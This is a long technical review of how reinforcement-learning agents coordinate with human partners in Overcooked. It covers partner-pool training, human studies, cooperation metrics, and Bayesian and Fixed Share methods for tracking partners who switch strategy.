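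A pool of 32 partners and their earlier versions still contains a limited number of ways to play. Liang and colleagues addressed this with GAMMA, a method that generates new partners. A neural network learns to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers that describes a player's style, and to reproduce the player's actions from that list. Changing the numbers produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of the recorded players. Each training episode uses one list throughout. The researchers could also choose lists close to those for recorded human play.

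In a test with 80 people, the version that used human recordings scored 91 in Counter Circuit, while the best agent trained directly with a simulated pool scored 76. That agent was trained with Maximum Entropy Population training, a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards partners for behaving differently from one another.

The result was less clear in a harder kitchen, where cooks could choose between onion and tomato soup. The GAMMA agent scored 93 and a simple proxy-trained agent scored 85. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The Maximum Entropy agent scored only 64. In this kitchen, a small amount of human data helped more than a large pool of simulated partners.

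Generated partners also inherit gaps in the data. One of the pools contained no partners that used tomatoes, because its training method avoided mixing players who might ruin each other's soups. The generative model trained on that pool never produced one that did, and the resulting agent scored 35 with people.

Zhang and colleagues went further by varying the kitchen as well, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained self-play agents across a large set of computer-generated kitchens, froze six of the agents along with earlier versions of each, and trained a new agent with them in the same range of kitchens. The new agent had a memory and was also trained to predict how the kitchen would look at the next timestep, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

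Varying the kitchens alone was not enough, as a test in a small foraging game showed. Two players score in this game only if they stand on the same one of two goals. When both the goal locations and the partner were new, agents trained by self-play across many maps scored about half as much as the new agent. They had learned to handle new maps but still relied on conventions.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agent in Overcooked with 73 people, each playing in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent scored higher with them than any of the five other agents did, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. People also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

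The most varied pool of partners did not produce the best agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situation, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. Their own pool scored 0.30, while the pool from CoMeDi, a method that pushes partners towards incompatible conventions, scored 0.43. Yet CoMeDi's agent did worse with people. The two methods also use different kitchens and networks, so the result shows that other parts of the training matter too, but not that variety is unhelpful.

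Training with one frozen partner per episode remains common. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws each partner at random from a pool of 16 and tests its agent with a second pool made the same way.

### Why variety need not teach an agent to watch for change

The guessing game shows what training with a varied pool rewards. Suppose half the training partners go left 90 per cent of the time and the other half go right 90 per cent of the time. The agent does not know which kind of partner it has, but the partner's habit never changes during a game. A good rule is to count the partner's moves and choose the side it has picked more often. After a few rounds the count nearly always identifies the partner's kind, and the agent earns about 0.90 with either kind.

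The same rule does much worse than guessing after the person switches at half-time. The count is then about 180 to 20 in favour of left, so the agent keeps choosing left for almost the whole second half and matches the person about one round in ten. The table gives the average points per round for this rule and three others over 400 rounds.

| Rule | Person favours left throughout | Person favours one side throughout, equally likely to be left or right | Person switches at half-time |
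|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy the person's last move | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Choose the side the person has chosen more often so far | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Choose the side the person chose more often in the last five rounds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The middle column represents training with a varied pool of partners. This training favours an agent that works out which partner it has and then sticks to its conclusion, but only weakly, because an agent that looks at just the last five rounds loses less than 0.01 points per round. An agent trained this way might therefore learn to discount old moves, or its memory might fade. But the training doesn't reward this, and the difference between the two rules shows up only with a partner who changes.

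An agent trained with varied partners may not learn to identify its partner. Biswas and colleagues point out that it may instead settle on a policy that works tolerably with everyone, or ignore the partner entirely. In Cramped Room, for example, an agent can make soup alone and keep out of the way.

Zhang and colleagues' agents did respond to their partners. The researchers had them play thousands of games with simulated partners at early, middle and late stages of training, and compared the agents' actions in the same situations. In all five kitchens, the actions varied with the partner's stage more than chance would explain. In Coordination Ring, for example, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent dropped its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner would probably add another. With an unskilled partner, it went to the other pot and completed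 a soup itself.

Walking to the farther pot to finish soups is the right way for an agent to treat a novice, but people often stop being novices while they play. If a person fumbles with the controls for the first half-minute and then gets the hang of them, the agent has to revise its estimate of their skill, or it will keep finishing soups that the person could now help with. Zhang and colleagues' simulated partners stayed at one level for the whole episode, so their agent never had to make such a revision in training. They also found that the agent's internal state captures a partner's broad level of skill but not the partner's specific intentions, so it would not show that a skilled cook had decided to walk the other way round the ring.

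When a partner changes between episodes rather than during one, an agent that starts each episode with an empty memory has no old evidence to mislead it. But it has to relearn the same person's habits in every game. Training doesn't reward it for carrying anything over, because the next episode pairs it with a new partner.

The clearest evidence that old observations can stop an agent from adapting comes from a simulated kitchen. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* favours whichever of several known strategies best predicts its partner's moves. The researchers built a second version that never discounts old evidence, and halfway through the episode they replaced the partner with one that had different preferences. Like the counting rule in the guessing game, the second version failed to update its belief, and it earned less in the second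 half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier paper on the same agent, attributes the loss to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the first partner.

Even an agent designed to adapt can take several episodes to adjust to a new partner. *CooT* tested an agent that adapts using its record of recent episodes. When its partner suddenly changed in Coordination Ring, the agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and up to six, to score as well as it would have if it had played with the new partner from the start.

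### People who differ and people who change

These simulations show that a change of partner can hurt an agent, but the studies with people do not show how often this happens or how much harm it does. When an agent does badly with a person, the person may have played unlike any training partner, or may have changed how they played during the game. Both lower the team's score, which is mainly what these studies measured.

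Yu and colleagues trained a Fictitious Co-Play agent in a kitchen where cooks could make onion or tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. Every partner in the training pool had settled on onion soup. When the agent met a partner who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomato soup and ruined it. That partner was different from the start, but the agent could ruin soups in the same way for a person who made onion soup for half the game and then switched to tomatoes.

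Praise for an agent is just as hard to interpret. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study began putting onions on the counter to save time, noticed that the agent started doing the same, and concluded that the agent had learned from them. The agent may have detected a change in the person's play, or it may only then have seen enough to identify what kind of partner it had.

The design of the studies gives little help. Each person spent only a short time with each agent, as the table shows.

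| Study | Agent's memory | Partner in each training episode | People | What each person played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues (2019) | None | A copy of itself, another agent in training or a human proxy | 60 | One game in each of five kitchens, always with the same type of agent |
| Strouse and colleagues (2021) | Yes | One frozen partner from a pool | 114 | 20 one-minute games, with a different agent each time a kitchen came up |
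| Liang and colleagues (2024) | Yes | One generated partner | 80 | One-minute games, with nine types of agent in random order |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Yes | One frozen partner from a pool, in a generated kitchen | 73 | One 200-timestep game with each of six types of agent |

In Strouse and colleagues' study, nobody played twice with the same agent in the same kitchen. People could learn the game and form an impression of an agent, but because the agents rotated, they had little time to settle into a convention with one and then abandon it.

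Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can even benefit when people adapt. The self-play agents did very badly with a proxy that never changed and less badly with real people, who could learn to avoid them. If the researchers' explanation is right, an agent trained with fixed partners may fail most visibly when its partner does not adapt to it. Adaptation is likely to hurt most when it makes the agent's picture of the person out of date, as when someone takes over a job the agent is still doing.

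The drop in success that Biswas and colleagues measured with adaptive partners does not separate the two causes either. Those partners changed in response to the agent, but their habit of waiting was also new to agents that had trained only with fixed partners. The mid-game partner swap is a cleaner test, because both partners came from the same set and two versions of one agent faced the same change. But the swap was complete and instantaneous, while people often change gradually.

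To separate the causes, researchers could build two frozen models of each person, one from early play and one from late play. If an agent did well with both models but badly with the person, the person's change during play would probably be the problem. If it did badly with either model, the person's style would be enough to explain the failure. This experiment would need far more data than current studies collect. Each participant in Zhang and colleagues' study played 1,200 timesteps, a small fraction of the recorded play used to build Carroll and colleagues' proxies for a single kitchen.

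A cheaper experiment would ask some participants to change direction in Coordination Ring at a signal and others to keep going the same way. The difference between the groups' scores would show how much changing direction lowers the score when the agent did nothing to cause it. The experiment would not cover people who turn round because the agent keeps blocking them.

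## What team scores hide when the person does the adapting

Suppose an agent always carries soup through the top right corner of Cramped Room. In the first game a person keeps getting in its way, and the team delivers six soups. By the fifth game the person has learned to stay out of the corner, and the team delivers nine. The agent still plays as it did at the start. The scores could have been the same if the agent had learned to walk round the person instead, so they do not show which player learned.

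Carroll and colleagues suspected that people's learning had narrowed the gap between the agents in their study. Such learning can also make a rigid agent look cooperative, even to the person playing with it. In the human test of *CooT*, people played eight games in a row with each agent without knowing which one it was. One was a plain imitation agent with no memory, so its policy was the same in every game. A participant wrote that it "acts stupid at first but learns very fast". Another thought that by the last game it had learned that they liked to leave onions on the middle counter.

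The researchers sorted the comments with a language model and checked the results by hand. Three of the 36 comments on the imitation agent described it as adapting, compared with nine for the agent that does adapt from game to game. Another person complained that the imitation agent got worse over time. The imitation agent's policy had not changed, so both impressions must have come from chance or from changes in the person's own play.

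### An agent that stood still

Having a person play in two different ways with the same agent can show how much the person contributes. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in Coordination Ring, using an agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained with a human proxy and released.

The ring runs around a central counter, and cooks who pass items across the counter hardly need to walk. Paleja and colleagues call passing items this way the "human-preferred" strategy. The person began by putting an ingredient on the counter. The agent then stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining episode before putting an onion in the pot, and the team scored 0.

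The researchers had worked out from repeated games how the agent usually played. When the person copied it, both cooks fetched their own ingredients and walked clockwise round the ring, and the team scored 40, or two soups at the usual 20 points each. The agent cooperated no better in this game than in the other. The person had given up a more efficient plan to suit it, which the score alone does not show.

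Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent may have failed because the recordings used to build its training partner did not include this strategy. If so, the agent faced a situation it had never practised. The case study illustrates the problem but does not show how often people run into it.

### Sharing ingredients or working apart

A decent score can also hide a better plan that the team never tried. Paleja and colleagues designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration to show this. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup made from only one of them earns 30, with a few extra points for steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot. The cooks can pass ingredients across a central counter to make mixed soups.

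The researchers wrote two fixed scripts for a pair of cooks. In one, each cook worked alone and served single-ingredient soups, and the pair scored 306. In the other, the cooks shared ingredients. Sharing took extra time, but it let them serve mixed soups, which raised the score by a third to 408.

An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged 295 with its simulated partners, about what two cooks score working separately, and people who played with it could not score much higher. Without the second script, 295 might have looked close to the best possible score.

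Paleja and colleagues think the training partners explain this. About a third of them were untrained and acted at random. An agent cannot rely on such a partner to pass it a tomato, so it learns to cook alone. Strouse and colleagues had found that including unskilled partners more than doubled the number of soups their agent delivered with a simulated human. Training with unskilled partners may therefore make an agent more reliable with novices but less likely to rely on any partner. Paleja and colleagues did not train an agent without the random partners to test this.

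### Fifty people and five kinds of agent

Paleja and colleagues next studied what happens when people play repeatedly with one agent. They randomly assigned 50 people to five conditions, ten in each. In four conditions, the agent's policy was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that leads to an action such as "get an onion". In each kitchen, these four agents started with the same tree.

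| Condition | Agent's policy | What happened between games |
|---|---|---|
| Person edits the agent | Decision tree | The person saw the tree and could change its questions and actions |
| Agent retrains | Decision tree | The agent updated a model of the person from recent play and trained with it for five minutes, then the person saw the new tree |
| Visible tree | Decision tree, never changed | The person saw the tree |
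| Hidden tree | Decision tree, never changed | A pause |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Neural network, never changed | A pause |

The agents in the last three conditions did not change. In the second condition, the agent went back to its old policy if five minutes of training had not improved its score in simulation.

Each person played four games in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, with the order of the kitchens chosen at random. The researchers asked them to aim for the highest score in the last game. They also changed Overcooked so that the agent could not win points simply by moving faster than a person.

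In Forced Coordination, teams did not improve significantly across the four games in any condition. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent reached higher best scores than teams in any other condition. Several people who edited their agent did better than all the Fictitious Co-Play teams in the third and fourth games, but most did not.

In Optional Collaboration, scores rose significantly when people edited the agent and when the agent retrained (p < 0.01 for each), but not with the three unchanging agents. In the last game, people who could edit the agent's tree also scored higher than people who could only look at it. The Fictitious Co-Play teams still scored higher than the teams with retrained or unchanging trees, but their advantage over the people who edited their agent was not significant.

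Scores did not rise with unchanging agents here. They also stayed flat over McDonald and Gonzalez's 20 games with a self-play agent, even though people took over more of the deliveries. A person's learning can raise the score with a rigid agent, as in the Cramped Room example, but it does not reliably do so. Four games with ten people per condition would also be too few to detect a modest rise. Paleja and colleagues recommend studying more games, since a team may do worse for a while before it settles on a strategy.

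The rise in the other two conditions is easier to interpret because the visible and hidden trees began at the same level. If practice alone had caused the rise, scores with those agents should have risen too. But a significant rise in one condition and none in another do not prove that the two differ, and the researchers do not report testing that difference directly.

When people edited the agent, they changed its policy by hand. People who already knew decision trees improved more across the games in this kitchen, which suggests that their own skill mattered. A curve of team scores would show the agent getting better, but not that a person had found the problem and fixed it.

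All five kinds of team scored well below the 408 that two copies of the cooperative script scored together in Optional Collaboration, the only kitchen where the researchers made this comparison. Paleja and colleagues call this a critical negative result for learning methods. The comparison is a little unfair to the human teams, because both scripts followed the same plan and never pressed a wrong key. Nobody tested the script with a human partner. People being slow may therefore explain some of the gap, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored only 295 even with simulated partners.

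### Tasks that need two cooks and tasks that do not

Paleja and colleagues could see that their agents were missing something because they had written a better plan themselves. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation directly. It distinguishes tasks with required cooperation, where the team cannot succeed unless every member takes part, from tasks with optional cooperation, where one player can do everything. Forced Coordination, with its barrier, requires cooperation. In Counter Circuit, cooperation is optional, so a person can make all the soups while the agent stands idle, and the team can still score well.

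Optional cooperation is also hard for agents to learn. If an agent in training leaves an onion on the counter and its partner has not yet learned to pick it up, the agent wastes time, and the learning algorithm makes that action less likely. Both agents can settle into working alone before either learns that passing onions is faster.

To measure cooperation, Biswas and colleagues describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. Picking up an onion from the counter requires that there is an onion on the counter, and putting one there makes that true. If player $j$ acts at time $t_0$ and player $i$ acts $k$ steps later, the two actions are interdependent when

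$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Here $\text{add}$ is the set of facts an action makes true and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts it needs. In words, one player's action has created something the other player's action needs.

Some of these pairs achieve nothing, as when two cooks pass the same onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues therefore call a pair constructive only if the object later contributes to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a delivered soup. The giver must also not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Biswas and colleagues also count attempts to cooperate, such as putting an onion where the partner could take it, and measure the share that the partner never acts on.

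They applied the measure to four kinds of agent: Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy, HSP and COLE. HSP comes from Yu and colleagues' method of training with partners that have private preferences, and COLE comes from a method that accounts for which partners an agent cooperates badly with. When each agent played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, the COLE and HSP pairs both scored 120. The COLE pair had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair had 1.8, so the same score came from very different amounts of cooperation.

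The researchers also recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, to play with the agents. The table gives the average results.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | People's attempts ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | People's attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum Entropy | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
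| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). The first correlation is partly due to the kitchen's layout, since no soup can reach the counter in Forced Coordination unless the cooks hand things over. The second is more informative, because people in Counter Circuit could manage without the agent, and there the score was a poor guide to whether the two had worked together.

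The measure counts an onion on the counter as an attempt to cooperate even if the person only wanted free hands, and some participants preferred to work alone. Cooks who work in parallel may also score well. When the agents played Counter Circuit with a human proxy, COLE had the most constructive interdependencies (7.5) but scored 100, while HSP had 4.5 and scored 160. The measure also tracks objects, so it would not detect when a person learns to keep out of the agent's way. It shows how much two players rely on each other's actions, but not which of them has adapted.

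When the partner is scripted, we know what it was trying to do. In Counter Circuit, the script kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to put in the pot and serve as soup. The agents ignored between 76 and 100 per cent of these attempts. COLE achieved 0.6 constructive interdependencies per game, against 4.4 when both cooks followed the plan. With the HSP and Fictitious Co-Play agents, the team scored nothing. A person in the script's place could have given up and made soup alone, and the team would have scored something. The script never changed its plan, so the agents' failure showed up in the score.

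Questionnaires gave only a faint sign of the problem. In the extended version of the paper, *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), people who had played Counter Circuit gave an average rating of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. This is above the neutral 3 (p = 0.003), although the agents had ignored most of those attempts. The p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats ratings from the same person as independent. People rated their partners as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents ignored a smaller share of attempts, than in Counter Circuit (p = 0.035), so they may have noticed the difference between the kitchens.

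Biswas and colleagues also added constructive interdependence to the training reward, as $r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{teaming}}$. In simulation, three kinds of agent learned to be steadily more interdependent with their partners while their task scores stayed about the same. The researchers did not test the retrained agents with people, so the results don't show that people would do better with them.

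An easier remedy is to test agents in kitchens where working alone scores poorly. In *CooT*'s simulations, eight methods scored between 106 and 134 in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work independently, but only between 4 and 46 in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also chose its kitchens to require coordination, but Asymmetric Advantages is one of them. Researchers evidently disagree about which kitchens reward solo play, and the score of a good solo player in Asymmetric Advantages would settle the matter.

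### Separating the person's learning from the agent's

Even in a kitchen that requires cooperation, a rising score could come from either player. Three controls help to separate them.

The simplest is to have some people play just as many games with an unchanging version of the agent. Suppose a team's score rises from 60 to 100 over eight games with an adaptive agent, and from 60 to 85 with the same agent when its adaptation is switched off. The agent's adaptation then accounts for about

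$$(100 - 60) - (85 - 60) = 15$$

of the 40 points, and the other 25 would have come anyway. The estimate is rough because people may learn an unchanging agent's habits faster than those of an agent that keeps shifting. The unchanging agent should also be the same in every other way. Otherwise the difference between the curves may come from how good each agent was to begin with.

Another control is to vary the order in which people meet the agents, so that each agent benefits equally from their practice. This does not explain why the score rises during the games with one agent, or stop people from carrying a habit from one agent to the next. Researchers can prevent people from carrying habits over by giving each person only one agent, but then they have to compare different people.

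The most informative control is to test each side against the other's earlier behaviour. Researchers would save the agent as it was in the first and last games, do the same for the person as far as possible, and test all four combinations. The numbers below are invented to continue the example.

| | Agent from the first game | Agent from the last game |
|---|---|---|
| Person as in the first game | 60 | 75 |
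| Person as in the last game | 85 | 100 |

The person's learning adds 25 points and the agent's adds 15, whichever version of the other player they play with. If the bottom right score were 120, the 20 points beyond these separate gains would come from the two having learned to suit each other.

None of the studies in the next table uses replay, and they use the other two controls unevenly.

| Study | Unchanging agent for as many games | Order of agents |
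|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Gonzalez | Yes, for 20 games, but with no adaptive agent to compare it with | One partner per person |
| Paleja and colleagues | Yes, three of them, for four games in each kitchen | One agent per person, with the kitchens in random order |
| *CooT* | Yes, three of them, for eight games each | Random |
| Biswas and colleagues (*NestRL*) | No, since both agents were designed to adapt | Balanced across people |
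| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Only one four-minute game with each agent | Random |

Paleja and colleagues come closest to the first control, because the retraining agent and the visible tree started with the same policy and differed only in whether the policy changed. *CooT* has the right design for measuring how people learn with unchanging agents, but it reports only each agent's average score with people over the eight games, so readers cannot compare the learning curves. In the *NestRL* study, success rose with one agent and stayed flat with the other. That comparison shows which agent's teams improved more, but not how much people would have improved with an agent that never changed. Participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* changed partners every round, so the study has no learning curve for any one agent.

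The agent is easy to reset for a replay. *CooT*'s agent, for example, adapts by consulting a record of its last five games, so emptying the record would return it to the state in which it began its first game. The person would also learn during the test, so the test would have to be short.

Reproducing how the person first played is harder. Researchers could play back a recording of the person's first game, but the recorded key presses would stop making sense once the agent moved differently. The recorded cook might walk into the agent or try to fill a pot that was already full. A human proxy, meaning a model of the player built from that first game, would react to the agent, but one short game provides too little data to build it. Researchers could instead pair the adapted agent with a new player. If the newcomer scored no higher than other beginners did with the original agent, the agent's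 adaptation would be of little use except, perhaps, to the person it had adapted to.

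## Tracking a partner who switches strategy

An agent that adapts during play has to judge from a few recent moves whether its partner has changed strategy. Further reinforcement learning during the game is too slow to keep up with such changes. In *CooT*, researchers kept training an agent built with Yu and colleagues' method while it played 50 episodes with each new partner. Across five kitchens, it averaged 56.3 points with the extra training and 56.2 without. Larger updates to its network made it play worse.

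Most methods for tracking a partner who switches strategy do the slow learning in advance. Researchers build a library of partner strategies and train a response to each one. During play, the agent only has to recognise which strategy the partner is using and use the matching response.

### A library of strategies and responses

Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (2024), brought this approach to Overcooked under the name Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse. They prepared the agent in three steps:

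1. They listed the jobs a partner might be doing. In most kitchens the list had four entries: put onions in the pot, deliver soup, do both, and "others". Scripts with some random noise played the first three, and a player that acted at random stood in for "others". For each entry, a small network learned to predict the player's next action.
2. They trained one agent per entry by reinforcement learning, with that entry as its only partner. The agent that trained with the onion loader, for example, had every reason to learn to deliver.
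3. They played every agent with every entry for 50 episodes and recorded the average score and how much it varied.

During a game, the program remembers the person's last 20 actions and the situations in which the person took them. Call this record $Q$. Each strategy $\tau$ in the library gives a probability $\tau(a_i \mid s_i)$ to each remembered action, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the strategy explains the record:

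$$P(Q \mid \tau) \propto \prod_{i} \tau(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The program then updates its belief $\xi_t(\tau)$, the probability that the person is following strategy $\tau$ at timestep $t$:

$$\xi_t(\tau) = \frac{P(Q \mid \tau)\,\xi_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(Q \mid \tau')\,\xi_{t-1}(\tau')}.$$

Finally, it mixes in $\beta(\tau)$, a belief carried over from earlier episodes:

$$\zeta_t(\tau) = \rho^t \beta(\tau) + (1-\rho^t)\,\xi_t(\tau).$$

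Because $\rho$ is slightly below 1, $\rho^t$ shrinks as the game goes on and the person's current play counts for more. The mixed belief $\zeta_t$ replaces $\xi_t$ at the next timestep.

The program picks the response with the best chance of beating a target score, which is the highest average score that any single response could expect under the current belief about the partner's strategy. The choice therefore takes into account how each response would do against the partner's other possible strategies, not only the most likely one.

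Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with one replayed game. The agent is holding a dish, ready to serve a soup, when the person takes the soup first. The agent puts the dish down and goes back to loading onions. In the same position, a proxy-trained agent keeps holding its dish, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent puts the dish down but then hesitates until the person has served the soup.

Wang and colleagues tried records of 5, 10, 20 and 50 actions, and 20 worked best overall. They made this comparison with frozen partners of low, medium and high skill, so it does not show which length is best when a partner switches strategy.

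### Fifty steps one way, then a turn

An invented example shows how quickly such a belief can change. Suppose the library holds two strategies for Coordination Ring. A clockwise cook steps clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2, and an anticlockwise cook does the reverse. The agent begins with equal belief in both. It watches its partner take 50 clockwise steps and then start walking anticlockwise.

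Ordinary exponential weighting gives each strategy a weight, multiplies it by the probability the strategy gave the latest action, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Old evidence counts as much as new evidence, so the agent needs 50 anticlockwise steps before the weights are equal again.

Fixed Share is a variant of exponential weighting that limits how small a weight can get. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which its designers call TALENTS, uses it to track partners. With $K$ strategies, the update is

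$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_{j} w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the loss of strategy $c$, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the partner's action, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. When $\eta = 1$, the left-hand formula is the ordinary weighting just described. The right-hand formula adds the sharing by taking a fraction $\alpha$ of every strategy's weight and dividing the total equally among all the strategies.

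With $\eta = 1$ and a sharing rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, each of the two strategies gets back 0.005 of the total weight at every step. While the partner walks clockwise, the weight of the anticlockwise strategy settles at about 0.007. When the partner turns round, that weight rises to 0.03, 0.12, 0.35 and then 0.68, so the agent favours the right strategy after four steps. It would take about four steps even if the partner had walked clockwise for 500 steps, because the weight would still be about 0.007 when the partner turned.

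The agent sometimes detects a switch that hasn't happened. In this example, even a steady clockwise cook steps anticlockwise a fifth of the time, and four anticlockwise steps in a row will make the agent infer that the cook has changed direction. So will some longer mixtures, such as five anticlockwise steps with one clockwise step in the middle. These false alarms happen roughly once every 400 steps, the length of a standard episode. A higher sharing rate makes the agent detect real switches faster but also causes more false alarms.

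| Sharing rate | Steps needed to notice the turn | Average steps between false alarms with a steady cook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary weighting) | 50, and more after a longer clockwise run | Practically none once the belief has settled |
| 0.001 | 6 | A few thousand |
| 0.01 | 4 | About 400 |
| 0.1 | 2 | About 30 |

A false alarm in this example usually lasts only a step or two, since the next clockwise step moves the agent's belief back. The harm depends on what the agent does in the meantime. It might block the other cook if it turns round in a narrow corridor and then turns back, while glancing at a different pot does no harm.

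Wang and colleagues' update reacts more slowly in the same example. For the first nine steps after the turn, most of the 20 remembered actions are still clockwise, so the record still points to the old strategy. The belief shifts to the new strategy after 11 or 12 steps for all three values of $\rho$ they tried (0.9, 0.95 and 0.99), provided the belief carried over from earlier episodes is evenly split. In return, the record is rarely misleading, since a steady clockwise cook fills more than half of it with anticlockwise steps only about once in 1,800 records.

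As Wang and colleagues write the update, the belief carries over between timesteps, so an action counts again at every timestep for as long as it stays in the record. Without the mixing step, the 50 clockwise steps would weigh as much as 810 single observations, and the agent would need 60 steps to change its belief, which is longer than with ordinary weighting. The mixing step prevents this by keeping some weight on every strategy, as sharing does in Fixed Share.

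### A library learned from recordings

Wang and colleagues list the time needed to write strategies by hand as one limit of their method. TALENTS instead gets its strategies from recorded games between programs.

Its designers first trained 24 agents with different preferences by adding or subtracting points for particular actions. One agent might gain 20 points whenever it washed a plate, and another might lose 30. A neural network then learned to compress 50 timesteps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and to predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current situation. A standard clustering method sorted the compressed records into groups, each representing one strategy.

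The designers then trained a single agent to respond to all the strategies. In each training episode, the network generated a partner from one group and the agent received the group's label. The label shifts the agent's preferences among its actions, so one network can respond differently to each group. During a real game, the agent has to infer the label. At each timestep, every strategy predicts the partner's action, Fixed Share updates the weights, and the agent uses the label with the highest weight.

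The number of groups strongly affects the score. Agents with 11 groups, the number the clustering method recommended for one kitchen, scored 866. Agents with one group, which cannot tell partners apart, scored 651, and agents with 16 groups scored 649. Having too many groups may split one way of playing into several, leaving the agent to choose between groups that predict nearly the same actions.

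TALENTS used a sharing rate of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.2, far from the settings in the 50-step example. These settings clearly favour quick reactions over stable beliefs, because old evidence fades within a few steps. In the two-strategy example, they would keep the agent's belief in either strategy below about 60 per cent, however long the partner walked one way. Two stray steps would be enough to change its choice, and it would wrongly detect a switch about every 20 steps when the cook kept to one strategy. The real library had more strategies, which may also differ more sharply, so the actual rate of false alarms could be quite different.

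Fixed Share comes with a mathematical guarantee. It compares the agent's total loss with that of somebody who knows in advance when the partner will switch and which strategy in the library fits each stretch of the game best. The difference between the two totals is the regret. For a game of $T$ timesteps, $N$ strategies and $m$ stretches, the regret with the best choice of sharing rate grows no faster than

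$$\sqrt{T\left(m \ln N + m \ln \frac{T}{m}\right)}.$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per timestep shrinks as the game gets longer. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* infers that with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. But the guarantee, as stated, covers errors in predicting the partner's actions, not the number of soups delivered. Two partners can act alike for most of a game and still need different responses at a critical moment. A rate of 0.4 is also unlikely to be the best choice for a partner who switches once or twice in a game, because it amounts to assuming that the partner may pick a new strategy on two of every five steps.

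Some agents choose among several responses without keeping an explicit belief about the partner's strategy. In the agent built by Ahmad and colleagues, a network with memory picks one of several learned skills and decides when to drop it. This avoids having to write down or cluster the partner's strategies, but the agent's training partners stay fixed throughout each episode.

### Tests with simulated switches

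Wang and colleagues tested their agent with scripted partners that changed jobs every episode, every two episodes, every 200 timesteps or every 100 timesteps. An episode lasted 600 timesteps, so a partner that switched every 100 timesteps could change jobs five times per episode. They ran 50 episodes in a row in each of four kitchens, and compared the agent with a self-play agent, a Fictitious Co-Play agent and a proxy-trained agent. Their agent scored highest in most cases.

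This test favoured the agent. The scripted partners switched among the jobs that Wang and colleagues had used to build the library, so the agent had a trained response for almost everything it met. The comparison agents had no such preparation. A harder test would use partners doing jobs that were not used to build the library.

The closest thing to that harder test is a comparison of libraries of different sizes in Soup Coordination, a kitchen with several recipes where the two cooks cannot get in each other's way. The partners were self-play agents saved at three stages of training, and the table gives the average score over ten episodes.

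| Partner's skill | Seven jobs plus "others" | Three jobs plus "others" | Three jobs without "others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 620.3 | 647.7 | 622.8 |
| Medium | 757.8 | 717.1 | 607.3 |
| Low | 689.8 | 668.9 | 40.0 |

Cutting the list from seven jobs to three made little difference. Removing "others" also made little difference with skilled partners, but with unskilled ones the score fell from 668.9 to 40.0. The response to "others" had trained with a partner that acted at random, so it must have learned to make soup by itself. Without it, the agent had only responses that rely on the partner to do a particular job, and an unskilled partner does none of those jobs reliably.

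The study's largest effect therefore comes from the agent's ability to cook alone, which matters most in a kitchen where nobody can obstruct it. This ability is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that the agent can follow a person from one plan to another. It also carries the danger that Paleja and colleagues saw in Fictitious Co-Play, where training with random partners may teach an agent not to rely on anyone.

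TALENTS ran the cleaner test of tracking, swapping the partner at timestep 1,200 of each 2,400-timestep game. Both partners came from a set of agents that TALENTS had not trained with. The version without sharing never caught up with the new partner. In a plot of the weights over one such game, the leading strategy changed after the swap.

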